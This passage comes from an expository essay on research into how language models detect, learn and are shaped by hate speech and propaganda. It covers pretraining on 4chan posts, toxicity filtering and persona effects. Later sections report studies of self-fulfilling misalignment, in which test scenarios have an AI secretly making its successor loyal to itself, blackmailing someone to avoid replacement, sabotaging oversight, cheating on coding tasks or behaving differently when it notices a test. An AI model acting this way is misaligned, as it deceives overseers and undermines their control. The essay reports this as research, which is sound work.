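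Subtle propaganda, like subtle hate speech, is harder for models to detect. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026), GPT-4.1 Mini detected persuasion in human-written texts with an F1 of 0.76. Its score fell to 0.49 on versions it had rewritten to persuade more subtly, and rose to 0.79 on versions it had made more intense. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell less on the subtle versions, from 0.75 to 0.67.

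Models seem to be better at writing propaganda than at recognising it. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), GPT-4o, Mistral 3 and Llama 3.1 wrote propaganda articles on request. A trained detector classified 99% of GPT-4o's and Mistral 3's articles as propaganda, and 77% of Llama 3.1's. But propaganda written on request may be cruder than real propaganda, and so easier to detect.

Most of these results come from small or older models. Creanga and colleagues found that newer models generally did better, so the strongest current models may score higher. But the 2020 articles and labels are probably also more likely to be in their training data, so a higher score on those articles would be hard to interpret.

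### What exposure adds to recognition

Training on hateful text can improve a model's ability to detect it. In *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) took BERT, a small language model that learns by filling in missing words, and trained it further on comments from communities that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. The model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists more than a million posts in the training data. *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021) gives the size of the data as about 43 million tokens.

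Caselli and colleagues then fine-tuned HateBERT and plain BERT on labelled examples and compared them on collections of offensive language, abuse and hate speech. HateBERT did better on all of them. It was less reliable when fine-tuned on one collection and tested on another, and the researchers suggest that this depends on whether the two sets of labels cover compatible kinds of language.

The same approach helped with propaganda. One of the leading teams in the 2020 competition trained BERT further on 10,000 articles from propaganda websites and reported that this step was important. Another used nine million fake, suspicious or highly partisan news articles. In experiments, adding 4chan posts to pretraining has also made toxicity easier to detect.

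These results support part of the protective argument, since a model that has read a lot of abuse learns its vocabulary and patterns. However, HateBERT was at first only learning to predict what the commenters wrote, which must also have made it assign a higher probability to abusive wording. Labelled examples then taught it which texts to flag. If the labels had been reversed, the model could have used the same knowledge just as well to select abuse for promotion.

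The source of a model's training data can also affect how well it recognises hate speech against particular groups. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) studied how political bias in training data affects models, and found that models with different leanings may judge hate speech differently depending on whom it targets. The paper argues that even non-toxic text can cause this unfairness if it contains subtle imbalances of opinion.

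In the leaflet's city, a model trained mainly on the majority's newspapers might quickly recognise an insult to the majority but miss a polite accusation against the minority. GPT-5-mini's uneven scores for different groups could have a similar cause, but Becker and colleagues didn't trace it. The uneven scores matter for the protective argument because a model learns to recognise prejudice partly from the same data it learns the prejudice from. If suspicion of a group appears as common sense in the training data, the model may not notice it in a new text.

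### Quotation, reclaimed slurs and false alarms

A historian who quotes a propaganda leaflet to refute it repeats many of its words. Philosophers distinguish using an expression from mentioning it, and a detector that ignores this distinction will flag the historian as well as the leaflet. Perspective API makes this kind of error when it marks replies to hate as hateful, which it tends to do.

*Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022) used Reddit comments containing slurs to measure the problem. The comments fall into several groups, including derogatory uses, uses by people who have reclaimed the word, and uses that are neither, which would include quoting or discussing it. The table gives the percentage of each group that a system classified as derogatory.

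| System | Derogatory | Neither derogatory nor reclaimed | Reclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 70.8 | 53.1 | 53.2 |
| BERT | 88.1 | 10.3 | 47.2 |
| Best version of BERT with information about the community | 88.1 | 9.0 | 39.6 |

Perspective wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless comments in both groups. The fine-tuned BERT flagged only about a tenth of the comments that were neither derogatory nor reclaimed, so a fairly small model can learn to handle most mentions. It still misjudged nearly half of the reclaimed uses, which are harder because the same sentence can be friendly or hostile depending on who says it to whom, and a detector often has only the sentence. Knowing which Reddit community a comment appeared in helped somewhat, as one would expect if the missing evidence lies outside the text.

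False alarms matter more in practice than F1 scores suggest, because hateful posts are usually rare. Take an invented forum with 10,000 posts, of which 2% are hateful, and a detector that catches 90% of the hateful posts and flags 5% of the rest:

hateful posts flagged = 0.90 × 200 = 180

other posts flagged = 0.05 × 9,800 = 490

share of flags that are right = 180 / (180 + 490) ≈ 27%

Nearly three-quarters of the detector's flags are wrong, even though it sounds accurate. This problem is less visible in test collections because they contain so much hate speech. About 46% of the texts in HateBench are hateful, and 82% of GPT-5-mini's flags on that collection were correct. It caught 92% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged about 18% of the others. With the same rates on the invented forum, fewer than one in ten of its flags would be correct. The share would probably be higher on real forums,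 since most posts there don't discuss religious or ethnic groups at all.

The errors wouldn't be spread evenly either. A hate speech detector rarely flags posts about cooking or football, but it might flag a survivor's testimony, a court report or a minority's own jokes. A developer who used such a detector to clean training data could remove many of the texts that explain what is wrong with the leaflet.

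### How an assigned persona changes the judgement

A model's judgement of hate speech also depends on the character it is playing. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) told four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to adopt each of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, then had them answer yes or no to whether a post was hate speech.

When Qwen2.5-7B played two characters that differ in only one trait, it gave opposite answers on 63% of about 20,600 tweets that people had labelled as either hateful or offensive but not hateful. This was the largest disagreement between any two characters. Other pairs disagreed on as few as 8% of the tweets.

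Yuan and colleagues also looked at the scores that the model gave to "yes" and "no" before it answered. As one of the two characters, it scored "yes" higher for every tweet. As the other, its scores were nearly even, leaning slightly towards "no". The persona seems to have mainly changed how readily the model answered "yes", and the model may have picked up much the same things in the tweets both times.

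For comparison, 293 students and university staff judged 20 of the tweets and reported their own personality types. People of the most severe type labelled 67.5% of the tweets as hate speech, and people of a few other types labelled just under half. Personality was therefore associated with people's judgements too, but only the model, in one of its roles, called every tweet hateful.

The experiment used small models and one-line personality descriptions, so it doesn't show how far a finished assistant's judgement could shift. But if post-training changes the assistant's character, its standard for hate speech may change too, even though it retains what it learned about hate speech. Testing how the default assistant classifies posts wouldn't reveal this. Testers would have to repeat the test with the personas that users request, and after each later round of training.

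### Classifying a text and grasping its intent

High scores on overt hate speech show that models can find the patterns people label as hateful. To reject the leaflet for the right reason, a model also needs to work out that the ministry is using the shortage to turn readers against their neighbours. Existing benchmarks test this ability only indirectly, and the 2020 propaganda competition was designed to leave out techniques that a reader can't judge from the text alone.

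Some evidence suggests that models represent more than wording. Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, had social scientists choose adjectives that describe the tone and intentions of hate speech and of replies to it. A language model rated how well each adjective fitted a text, and a small classifier then labelled the text from those ratings alone. Its F1 averaged 0.69 over five collections, and it beat the most recently reported results on four of them. The ratings evidently carry much of the relevant information, but they could still rest on telltale phrases, since a text full of insults will score high on any adjective for aggression.

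Models are poor judges of replies to hate speech, a task that requires some understanding of what the original was meant to do. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared models' ratings of such replies with those of experts. The models' ratings of whether a reply was suitable agreed with one another, but their agreement with the experts' ratings was close to zero. Even with larger models and more elaborate prompts, agreement never rose above what the paper describes as fair.

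Researchers could separate the two abilities by keeping a text's wording fixed and changing the evidence about its author. Suppose a notice says that certain families have full cellars. In one version, the model also sees a relief office's request that those families share their supplies, and in the other, it sees a memo in which the minister admits the cellars are empty. A model that relies on wording will judge the notice the same way in both versions. The opposite test keeps the purpose fixed and changes the words, as SoftHateBench does and the story about newcomers and coal would. This test should include as many harmless texts as harmful ones on the same subjects, so that a model can't pass by flagging everything.

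Prediction is a stricter test, because a model that understands an author's intent should be able to predict what the author will do next. The ministry and a neighbour who believes its story may spread the same accusation. If both learn that the warehouse is empty, the neighbour might apologise, while the ministry would more likely announce that the families had moved the flour. A model that expects the same response from both has recognised the accusation without understanding what either intended by it.

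Researchers could also look inside the model for a direction in its internal activity that represents an author's wish to deceive. If they found one, they could use activation steering to strengthen or weaken it while keeping the text the same. If this changed both the model's verdict and its prediction of the author's next move, that would suggest the model uses an estimate of intent. If only the verdict changed, the direction might just affect how readily the model says yes.

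## What adding or removing hateful text in pretraining does

The most direct way to find out what hateful text does to a model is to pretrain several models that differ only in how much of it they are trained on. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with posts from 4chan. Models trained on the posts produced more toxic text by default, but they were also easier to control afterwards, and with the right treatment they ended up less toxic than models trained without them.

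### Adding 4chan posts

The Harvard group trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from scratch on mixtures of ordinary web text and 4chan posts. The web text came from C4, a widely used collection of filtered pages, and the posts came from /pol/, the board that Kilcher had used for GPT-4chan. The proportion of 4chan data ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. The researchers kept the amount of C4 text the same in every mixture, so adding 4chan data didn't reduce the ordinary text, and the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, from different random starting points.

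The base models got steadily better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan text grew. They were tested on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about 13 demographic groups, which they had to classify as toxic or not. Their general knowledge hardly changed. Among models trained on equal numbers of tokens, scores on a broad multiple-choice exam went from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% at 20%, then back to 31.4% at 25%. Guessing would score about 25%, so all of these models had little general knowledge.

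Li and colleagues then measured how well toxicity could be detected from the models' internal activity. They recorded the activity of each attention head, a small component that passes information between tokens, on 8,960 ToxiGen texts. For each head, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that used only that head's activity to predict whether people had judged a text toxic. Probes were more accurate on average for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the model trained with none (p = 0.0002). The difference was small (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points), but the 4chan model had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate. These heads matter most for controlling toxicity because the researchers intervened only on the heads with the most accurate probes.

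They also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, and counted about six toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model. "Gay" is on the clean model's list, and "Jews" is on the 4chan model's. A model that represents a group's name as close to toxicity may have learned that people often attack the group, but pushing the model away from toxicity could also make it avoid mentioning the group.

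### Entanglement and the cost of steering

Li and colleagues explain the easier control by how a model stores concepts. Activation steering, which Wang and colleagues used on the toxic persona, pushes a model's internal activity along a concept's direction or against it. A model has more concepts than it has dimensions to store them in, so the directions can't all be at right angles. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as the largest overlap between its direction and any other:

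entanglement of concept i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Each v is a vector of length 1, so the dot product of two of them is the cosine of the angle between them. Taking the absolute value treats concepts that point in opposite directions as being as closely related as concepts that point in the same direction.

Entanglement makes steering costly. If a developer pushes the activity a distance α away from toxicity, the amount of every other concept j changes as well:

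change along v_j = −α × (v_toxicity · v_j)

If the directions for toxicity and religion have a cosine of 0.8, pushing a model 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8 units away from religion, and it may have trouble saying anything sensible about the minority in the bread shortage. With a cosine of 0.2, the same push moves it only 2 units away from religion, so the developer can push harder before the model's other abilities suffer.

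To see how training data affects entanglement, the researchers built a toy model with four dimensions and trained it on sequences from three simple random processes, which gave it 12 features to represent. With N directions in M dimensions, at least one must have an entanglement of √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) or more, which is about 0.43 for 12 directions in four dimensions. The typical value in the toy model was around 0.8. When one process supplied very little of the data, its features were more entangled than the rest, and their entanglement fell sharply as its share grew.

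On this account, a model trained on cleaned text has seen too little toxicity to represent it in a separate direction. That is plausible, but Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy model. Their evidence for Olmo-1B is the more accurate probes, and a probe can become more accurate without the direction it finds becoming more separate from others.

### Toxicity after prompting, steering and further training

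The researchers next gave the models 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts and used Perspective API to score the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. To make the output less toxic, they tried an instruction to be respectful, steering the 30 most suitable attention heads at three strengths, supervised fine-tuning, and preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Its loss columns give the prediction loss on ordinary web text, which rises when a treatment damages the model.

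| Treatment | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicity-Prompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicity-Prompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
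| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without any treatment, the 4chan model is clearly more toxic than the clean model, as people who hold the exposure view would expect. After every treatment, it is less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text in the data rose to 10%, then increased at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues consider 10% the best share for their set-up and say that developers would have to find their own.

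The researchers overstate their result when they report that weak steering of the 4chan model beat all the alternatives while doing the least damage to the model. On RealToxicityPrompts, the clean model with strong steering scored 13.3, well below the weakly steered 4chan model's 20.1, although at a higher loss. It is fairer to compare two models with about the same loss, such as the 4chan model under medium steering (2.85) and the clean model under strong steering (2.88). The 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3), so for heavy steering, its advantage depends on the test. The researchers trained their probes on ToxiGen, which may be why steering did so well there.

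The losses also only partly fit the entanglement explanation. Weak steering raised the loss by 0.03 in both models but removed far more toxicity from the 4chan model, as expected if its direction were cleaner. Strong steering raised the loss by only 0.28 in the clean model but by 0.61 in the 4chan model, which means the 4chan model gave the actual next token a little over half the probability it gave before, on a geometric average. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the same setting may push the 4chan model further.

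Steering may also have helped against deliberate attacks. The researchers ran an automated attack that searches for prompts that make a model produce harmful text. Without steering, the attack succeeded in at least 80% of 200 attempts against each model. With strong steering, it succeeded in 46% of attempts against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a difference of 15 attempts that could easily be due to chance.

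### Control and rejection

In steering, a developer finds the direction for toxicity and subtracts it each time the model runs, so the model itself hasn't rejected anything. If the developer stops, the 4chan model is again the more toxic of the two. Adding the direction instead would presumably make it even more toxic, and a cleaner direction would make that easier too.

The rows for prompting and preference training are more relevant to rejection. An instruction to be respectful works only if the model can recognise for itself what is disrespectful. It lowered the clean model's score on RealToxicityPrompts by 0.2 points and the 4chan model's by 21. Preference training changes the weights, so nobody has to intervene afterwards, and it left the 4chan model less than half as toxic as the clean model on the same test. Reading a lot of abuse seems to have made later training more effective at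 reducing toxicity. Supervised fine-tuning also lowered the 4chan model's score on that test, from 46.1 to 25.8, but this was only about two points below the clean model's score, which had changed little.

This supports part of the argument that understanding protects a model. These models learned to recognise toxicity from hateful text, and some later treatments could use that knowledge to suppress toxic output. But the models showed no sign of suppressing it by themselves. Their default output became more like the text they had read, and the developers decided what the models should avoid.

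The study has other limits. All the toxicity scores come from Perspective, so a model that politely blames a minority for a bread shortage would count as non-toxic. The researchers also had no comparison model trained with 10% harmless forum posts, so some of the effect could come from adding informal conversation to a collection of web pages. And the models were small and briefly trained. Olmo 3 was trained on almost 300 times as much text, of which 4chan posts would need to make up only about 0.1% to match the number of 4chan tokens in the 25% mixture. If a clear direction for toxicity depends on the absolute amount of hateful text rather than its share of the data, large models may already have one without any deliberate additions.

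### What toxicity filters cost

Most developers remove toxic text from pretraining data instead of adding it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) measured the effects with models of 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers scored the documents in C4 for toxicity with Perspective, removed those above a threshold and pretrained a model on the rest. They also tried removing the least toxic documents instead. They fine-tuned each model on the detection and question-answering tasks before testing it, so differences between models should come from pretraining. The table shows percentage changes relative to the model trained on the full data.

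| Documents removed | Data left | Toxicity detection | Toxic generation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |

Stricter filters made the models less toxic but also worse at detecting toxicity, which agrees with the Harvard results from adding toxic text. A threshold of 0.7 cut toxic generation by almost a quarter and average detection scores by less than 2%. The losses in detection were uneven. Even the strictest filter lowered scores by less than two points on two of the four detection tests. On the hardest of the others, a set of adversarial examples that people wrote to fool classifiers, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6.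 Heavy filtering therefore did the most damage on cases that a simple detector would miss, which probably include politely worded hate speech.

The drop in question answering could come simply from having less data, as Longpre and colleagues point out, but their other experiments suggest that it also matters which documents are removed. When they filtered C4 for quality, keeping text that resembles Wikipedia, books and selected websites, removing 27% of the data improved question answering by 1.2%. A toxicity filter that removed 24% made it 2.0% worse. In the Pile, another large collection, books had the most toxic and sexual content of any domain and also scored high for quality, so a toxicity filter will remove many novels.

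Perspective also scored the models' output in these experiments, so part of the measured benefit may come from using the same classifier for both tasks, which Hartmann and colleagues warn about.

### Whose text the filters remove

The published version of C4 used a cruder method, leaving out every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. The list was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the collection with and without this step to see what it had removed.

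The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but these held 21% of the tokens. The removed documents were on average over three times as long as the others, presumably because a longer text is more likely to contain a listed word. The list would remove a long history of a persecution that quotes one slur but keep a short, courteous leaflet from the ministry.

When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, only 31% were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, law and politics. Of the 22 kinds of identity they searched for, the list was most likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation. In a sample of 50 removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage.

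The list also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. These dialect labels come from a statistical model trained on tweets. The model may misjudge longer documents, and its labels don't show who wrote them. But labelling errors are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. Dodge and colleagues advise against using word lists to filter web text.

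The text that remained wasn't free of prejudice. Dodge and colleagues gave 294,000 questions to a question-answering model pretrained on C4, each making it choose between people of two ethnicities. In one, it had to say which of two women was a bad driver. The model tended to link Jewish people with good qualities and Arabs with bad ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". C4's articles from Al Jazeera had no such gap. The researchers don't claim to have shown that the text caused the model's bias, but the exposure view predicts this pattern, and filtering by a list of rude words could not have prevented it.

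Newer filters have some of the same problems. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters on sentences from about 100,000 web pages. The filters were C4's word list, a list of slurs, HateBERT, and a toxicity classifier from Dolma, an open training collection. They also tested three guardrail models, which check prompts and answers while a system is in use.

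Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of those that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. All three guardrails showed the same pattern, but the list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often.

These percentages cover only the selected sentences, so they don't show what share of all mentions of a group a filter would remove. C4's list flagged 99.3% of the selected sentences about Central Americans, for example, but that could happen even if the filters rarely flagged sentences about them. Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1% of the same sentences and HateBERT 0.4%, so the 99.3% figure is better evidence about C4's list than about filters in general.

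Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The true error rate is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students' reasons for keeping text included political viewpoints (54 sentences) and first-person testimony (16).

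One of the political sentences accuses an American party of bringing in large numbers of foreigners, under the guise of asylum, to win votes. No filter flagged it, although all three guardrails did. Like the ministry's leaflet, the sentence contains no slur and attributes a hidden purpose to the people it attacks. The reason given for keeping it is that models would otherwise lose a political point of view, but that would apply to a lot of propaganda. A developer who wants to remove propaganda from pretraining data therefore needs someone to decide which political accusations count as propaganda, as well as a better classifier.

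### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Filtering has worked much better at keeping models ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed any document with at least two terms from a specialised list, about 8% to 9% of the documents. On the version of the dangerous-topics test without answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

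The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology still left the filtered models well behind ordinary ones. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, while filtering remained effective for 10,000 steps.

However, the filtered models still did well on the same kind of question when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. For biology this is tolerable, because a user must first find the dangerous information. It can even be useful, since a company could give only trusted researchers access to a database of that information.

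We can learn little about filtering hate speech from the success with biology, because the two kinds of filtering have different aims. O'Brien and colleagues wanted the model to lack dangerous knowledge, and a model that knows nothing about enhancing viruses can fail to answer questions about it. A developer who filters hate speech usually wants to change the model's dispositions, and ignorance is a side effect that can do harm. If the model knows nothing about scapegoating, it will still answer the pupil who asks why bread was short, but it will be less able to explain what is wrong with the ministry's story.

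It is also much harder to keep a model ignorant of hate than of weapons biology. Weapons biology depends on specialised facts that appear in a limited set of documents with distinctive vocabulary. Hateful writing requires only the name of a group, a grievance and an accusation, all of which a model learns from ordinary text. In experiments by Longpre and colleagues, the strictest filter removed 39% of the data, yet the model's score for toxic output on toxic prompts fell only from 84.6 to 55.0. A user can also supply whatever the model lacks by pasting in the ministry's leaflet and asking for another like it.

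*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) considers harmful behaviour more generally and argues that models can generalise to unsafe behaviour from safe data alone. It describes an artificial medical world in which some users ask for treatment and others ask how to hurt someone. A textbook's statement that a certain drug causes heart failure is a useful warning, but it also answers a poisoner's question. One of the study's filters removes all statements about unsafe outcomes, which would also deprive honest patients of the warning. An accurate report that one district received more flour than another could likewise help both a relief office and a ministry looking for someone to blame. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) investigates the separate case of text about AI systems.

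## Whether later training overrides what pretraining taught

Text about AI systems is convenient for studying whether a model adopts what it reads, because developers tell the finished model that it is an AI assistant. If its pretraining data contained many stories in which AI systems deceive people or resist being switched off, researchers can put the model in a similar situation, without mentioning the stories, and see what it chooses. A propaganda leaflet doesn't allow such a direct test, because it describes a ministry and a minority, not how an AI assistant behaves.

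Researchers worry that a model could learn from its training data that AI systems tend to act against people's wishes, and then act that way itself because it is playing the role of an AI. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Findings about such text may not carry over to hate speech. On the persona account, an old leaflet should affect the assistant less than a story about a disloyal AI. But hate speech could also do harm by changing what the model believes about people, even if the assistant's picture of itself stays the same. A test of whether an AI resists shutdown wouldn't detect that change.

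### Pretraining on stories about good and bad AI

*Alignment Pretraining* reports the fullest experiment. The researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining on more carefully chosen material. The first model had ordinary data. For the second, they used a list of terms to remove documents about AI, about 9% of the collection, and repeated other documents to replace them. For the other two, they added about 1% synthetic documents to the ordinary data, such as invented news articles, lectures and film plots in which an AI faces a serious choice. The AI behaves badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

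They then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own goals. The bad option always offers the AI some practical benefit, such as more resources. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503, which came from a textbook on AI safety. The table gives the percentage of bad choices. For the last column, the models had been through post-training and had a prompt describing them as helpful, honest and harmless.

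| Pretraining data | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained model, matched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Bad examples added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Good examples added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

Text about AI clearly affected the base models' choices. Removing it lowered the rate of bad choices by 14 percentage points on the matched questions and 18 on the held-out ones. Adding bad examples raised the rate by only 6 points on the matched questions and not at all on the held-out ones, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains many examples of rogue AI. The good examples had by far the largest effect.

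There are reasons to discount that effect somewhat. For each matched question, the training data included about 2,800 documents in which an AI makes the right choice, with reasons. The held-out result shows that the model learned more than a set of answers, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and on similar subjects. Stories less like the test helped much less. Classic novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kindly AI companion, brought little improvement. If text about people works the same way, essays against scapegoating will mainly help a model with cases like those in the essays.

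### What survived post-training

All four models went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and then roughly 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This narrowed the differences between them but didn't override what pretraining had taught, since a gap of 25 points remained between the good-example model and the ordinary one.

The bad-example model's result is harder to interpret. The model was the worst of the four before post-training but 13 points better than the ordinary model afterwards. The researchers compare this with the 4chan experiments, where text that made a model's default behaviour worse also made later training more effective.

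However, a small amount of bad text near the end of base training left a worse assistant than a much larger amount spread throughout. When the researchers added the bad examples only during midtraining, or in a short extra stage after it, the base models chose badly 67% and 74% of the time. After post-training, with the same prompt, these models still chose badly 42% and 43% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model and 21% for the model trained on bad examples throughout. They had seen only about a tenth as much synthetic text as the 21% model.

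This comparison supports only tentative conclusions. The researchers trained only one model on each mixture, and they have no clear explanation for why the bad-example model's score improved sharply early in midtraining, when its data still contained the same proportion of bad examples. If the pattern is real and applies to propaganda, developers should worry more about what goes into the last phase of base training than about propaganda scattered across the web.

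The content of the post-training data matters too. Its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse, including toxicity, and hardly at all with AI systems that deceive people or seek power. The researchers suggest this mismatch is why the good-example model got slightly worse during post-training, from 9% to 13%, when they tested it without a system prompt. The mismatch would be smaller for overt hate speech. Ordinary post-training covers toxic requests directly, so it should override more of what the model learned from abusive text. The official's request for rationing rules is more like the AI questions, because post-training probably includes nothing similar.

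A model can also get a low score without good examples in pretraining. Olmo 2, an open model of similar size, chose badly only 8% of the time with the same prompt, without any of the synthetic documents. It differs from the test models in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it suggests that better training of the usual kind might have closed much of the gap.

### OpenAI's test with a reasoning model

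In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same idea on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's small reasoning models. The researchers made two versions of a pretrained model by training it further on 230,000 of the published synthetic documents, about 340 million tokens, showing either good or bad AI behaviour. A third version skipped this step. All three then learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the documents' effect.

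On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on good examples did best of the three and the one trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. But the differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models chose good answers far more often than the earlier models did.

The order did not hold on tests that looked less like the documents. The researchers ran seven chat tests on matters such as deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic and willingness to sabotage human oversight. The good-example and bad-example models scored about the same on five of them. Of the other two, the good-example model did better on a scenario that tempts a model to blackmail someone who threatens to replace it, and the bad-example model did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being in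 difficult decisions.

Oddly, both models trained on synthetic documents did at least as well on every chat test as the model trained without them. Learning about AI misconduct seems to have done no harm in these tests, and possibly some good, whichever way the AI in the documents behaved.

OpenAI's last group of tests used multi-step tasks, such as coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating. Results varied by task, and on average the three models did not differ significantly.

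OpenAI's researchers tentatively suggest that bad examples help because documents about misconduct make such failures more prominent in the model, so that reinforcement learning instils good tendencies more efficiently. That would fit the 4chan experiments and the bad-example model in *Alignment Pretraining*. But the reinforcement learning here rewarded only correct answers in mathematics, coding and reasoning, so it isn't obvious where the good tendencies came from. The researchers also say the documents may have made the models better at noticing when they are being tested, in which case the good scores would partly reflect models being more careful because they noticed the test.

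### Why the results differ

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | *Alignment Pretraining* | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | About the size of o4-mini |
| Stage at which documents were added | Throughout pretraining, or only near the end | Between pretraining and post-training |
| Amount of synthetic text | About 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million near the end | About 340 million tokens |
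| Later training | Example answers and preference pairs, some about safety | Example answers and reinforcement learning, none about safety |
| Tests | Multiple-choice questions | The same questions, chat tests and multi-step tasks |

Differences between the tests probably explain most of the conflict. Both groups found the same order when they used the same questions, and the disappointing results come from tests that *Alignment Pretraining* didn't include. The failure of the rewritten novels supports this explanation, since those stories were also very different from the questions. A 6.9-billion-parameter model couldn't have managed most of the multi-step tasks, so nobody knows whether the large effects in the first experiment would have appeared on those tasks.

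The stage of training is a less likely explanation. In the first experiment, documents added late affected base models more than documents added throughout, so OpenAI's late start should have helped. The amount of text doesn't obviously explain the conflict either, because 340 million tokens is not far below the 500 million that worked near the end of base training. It may still have been too little for a model that had presumably seen much more ordinary text, a possibility OpenAI's researchers mention.

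Reasoning and reinforcement learning could well have contributed. OpenAI's models reasoned before every answer, which gives a model a chance to change its initial answer. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that the method of later training matters. The researchers trained a model on documents about AI clerks that follow a fairness charter when assigning work. After supervised fine-tuning on examples that fitted either the charter or simple cost-cutting, the documents raised the share of decisions that followed the charter by 34%. With reinforcement learning on the same kind of task, without reasoning, the increase was only 8%, and the model mostly cut costs.

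Anthropic reports that some effects of early training on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow survive reinforcement learning. OpenAI's result is therefore stronger evidence against relying on one kind of fictional scenario than against shaping a model before post-training in general.

### Alignment elasticity

A more pessimistic theory is that post-training never really replaces what pretraining taught, and that the old behaviour returns under slight pressure. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They define a model as elastic if a simple procedure, using far less data than the original alignment training, can return it close to its earlier state.

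They derive the effect by treating a language model as a program that compresses its training data, which is mathematically equivalent to predicting it. Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining set and a small alignment set, and then some new data disturbs it slightly. Up to a constant factor, their theorem gives

change on alignment data ≈ (size of pretraining data / size of alignment data) × change on pretraining data

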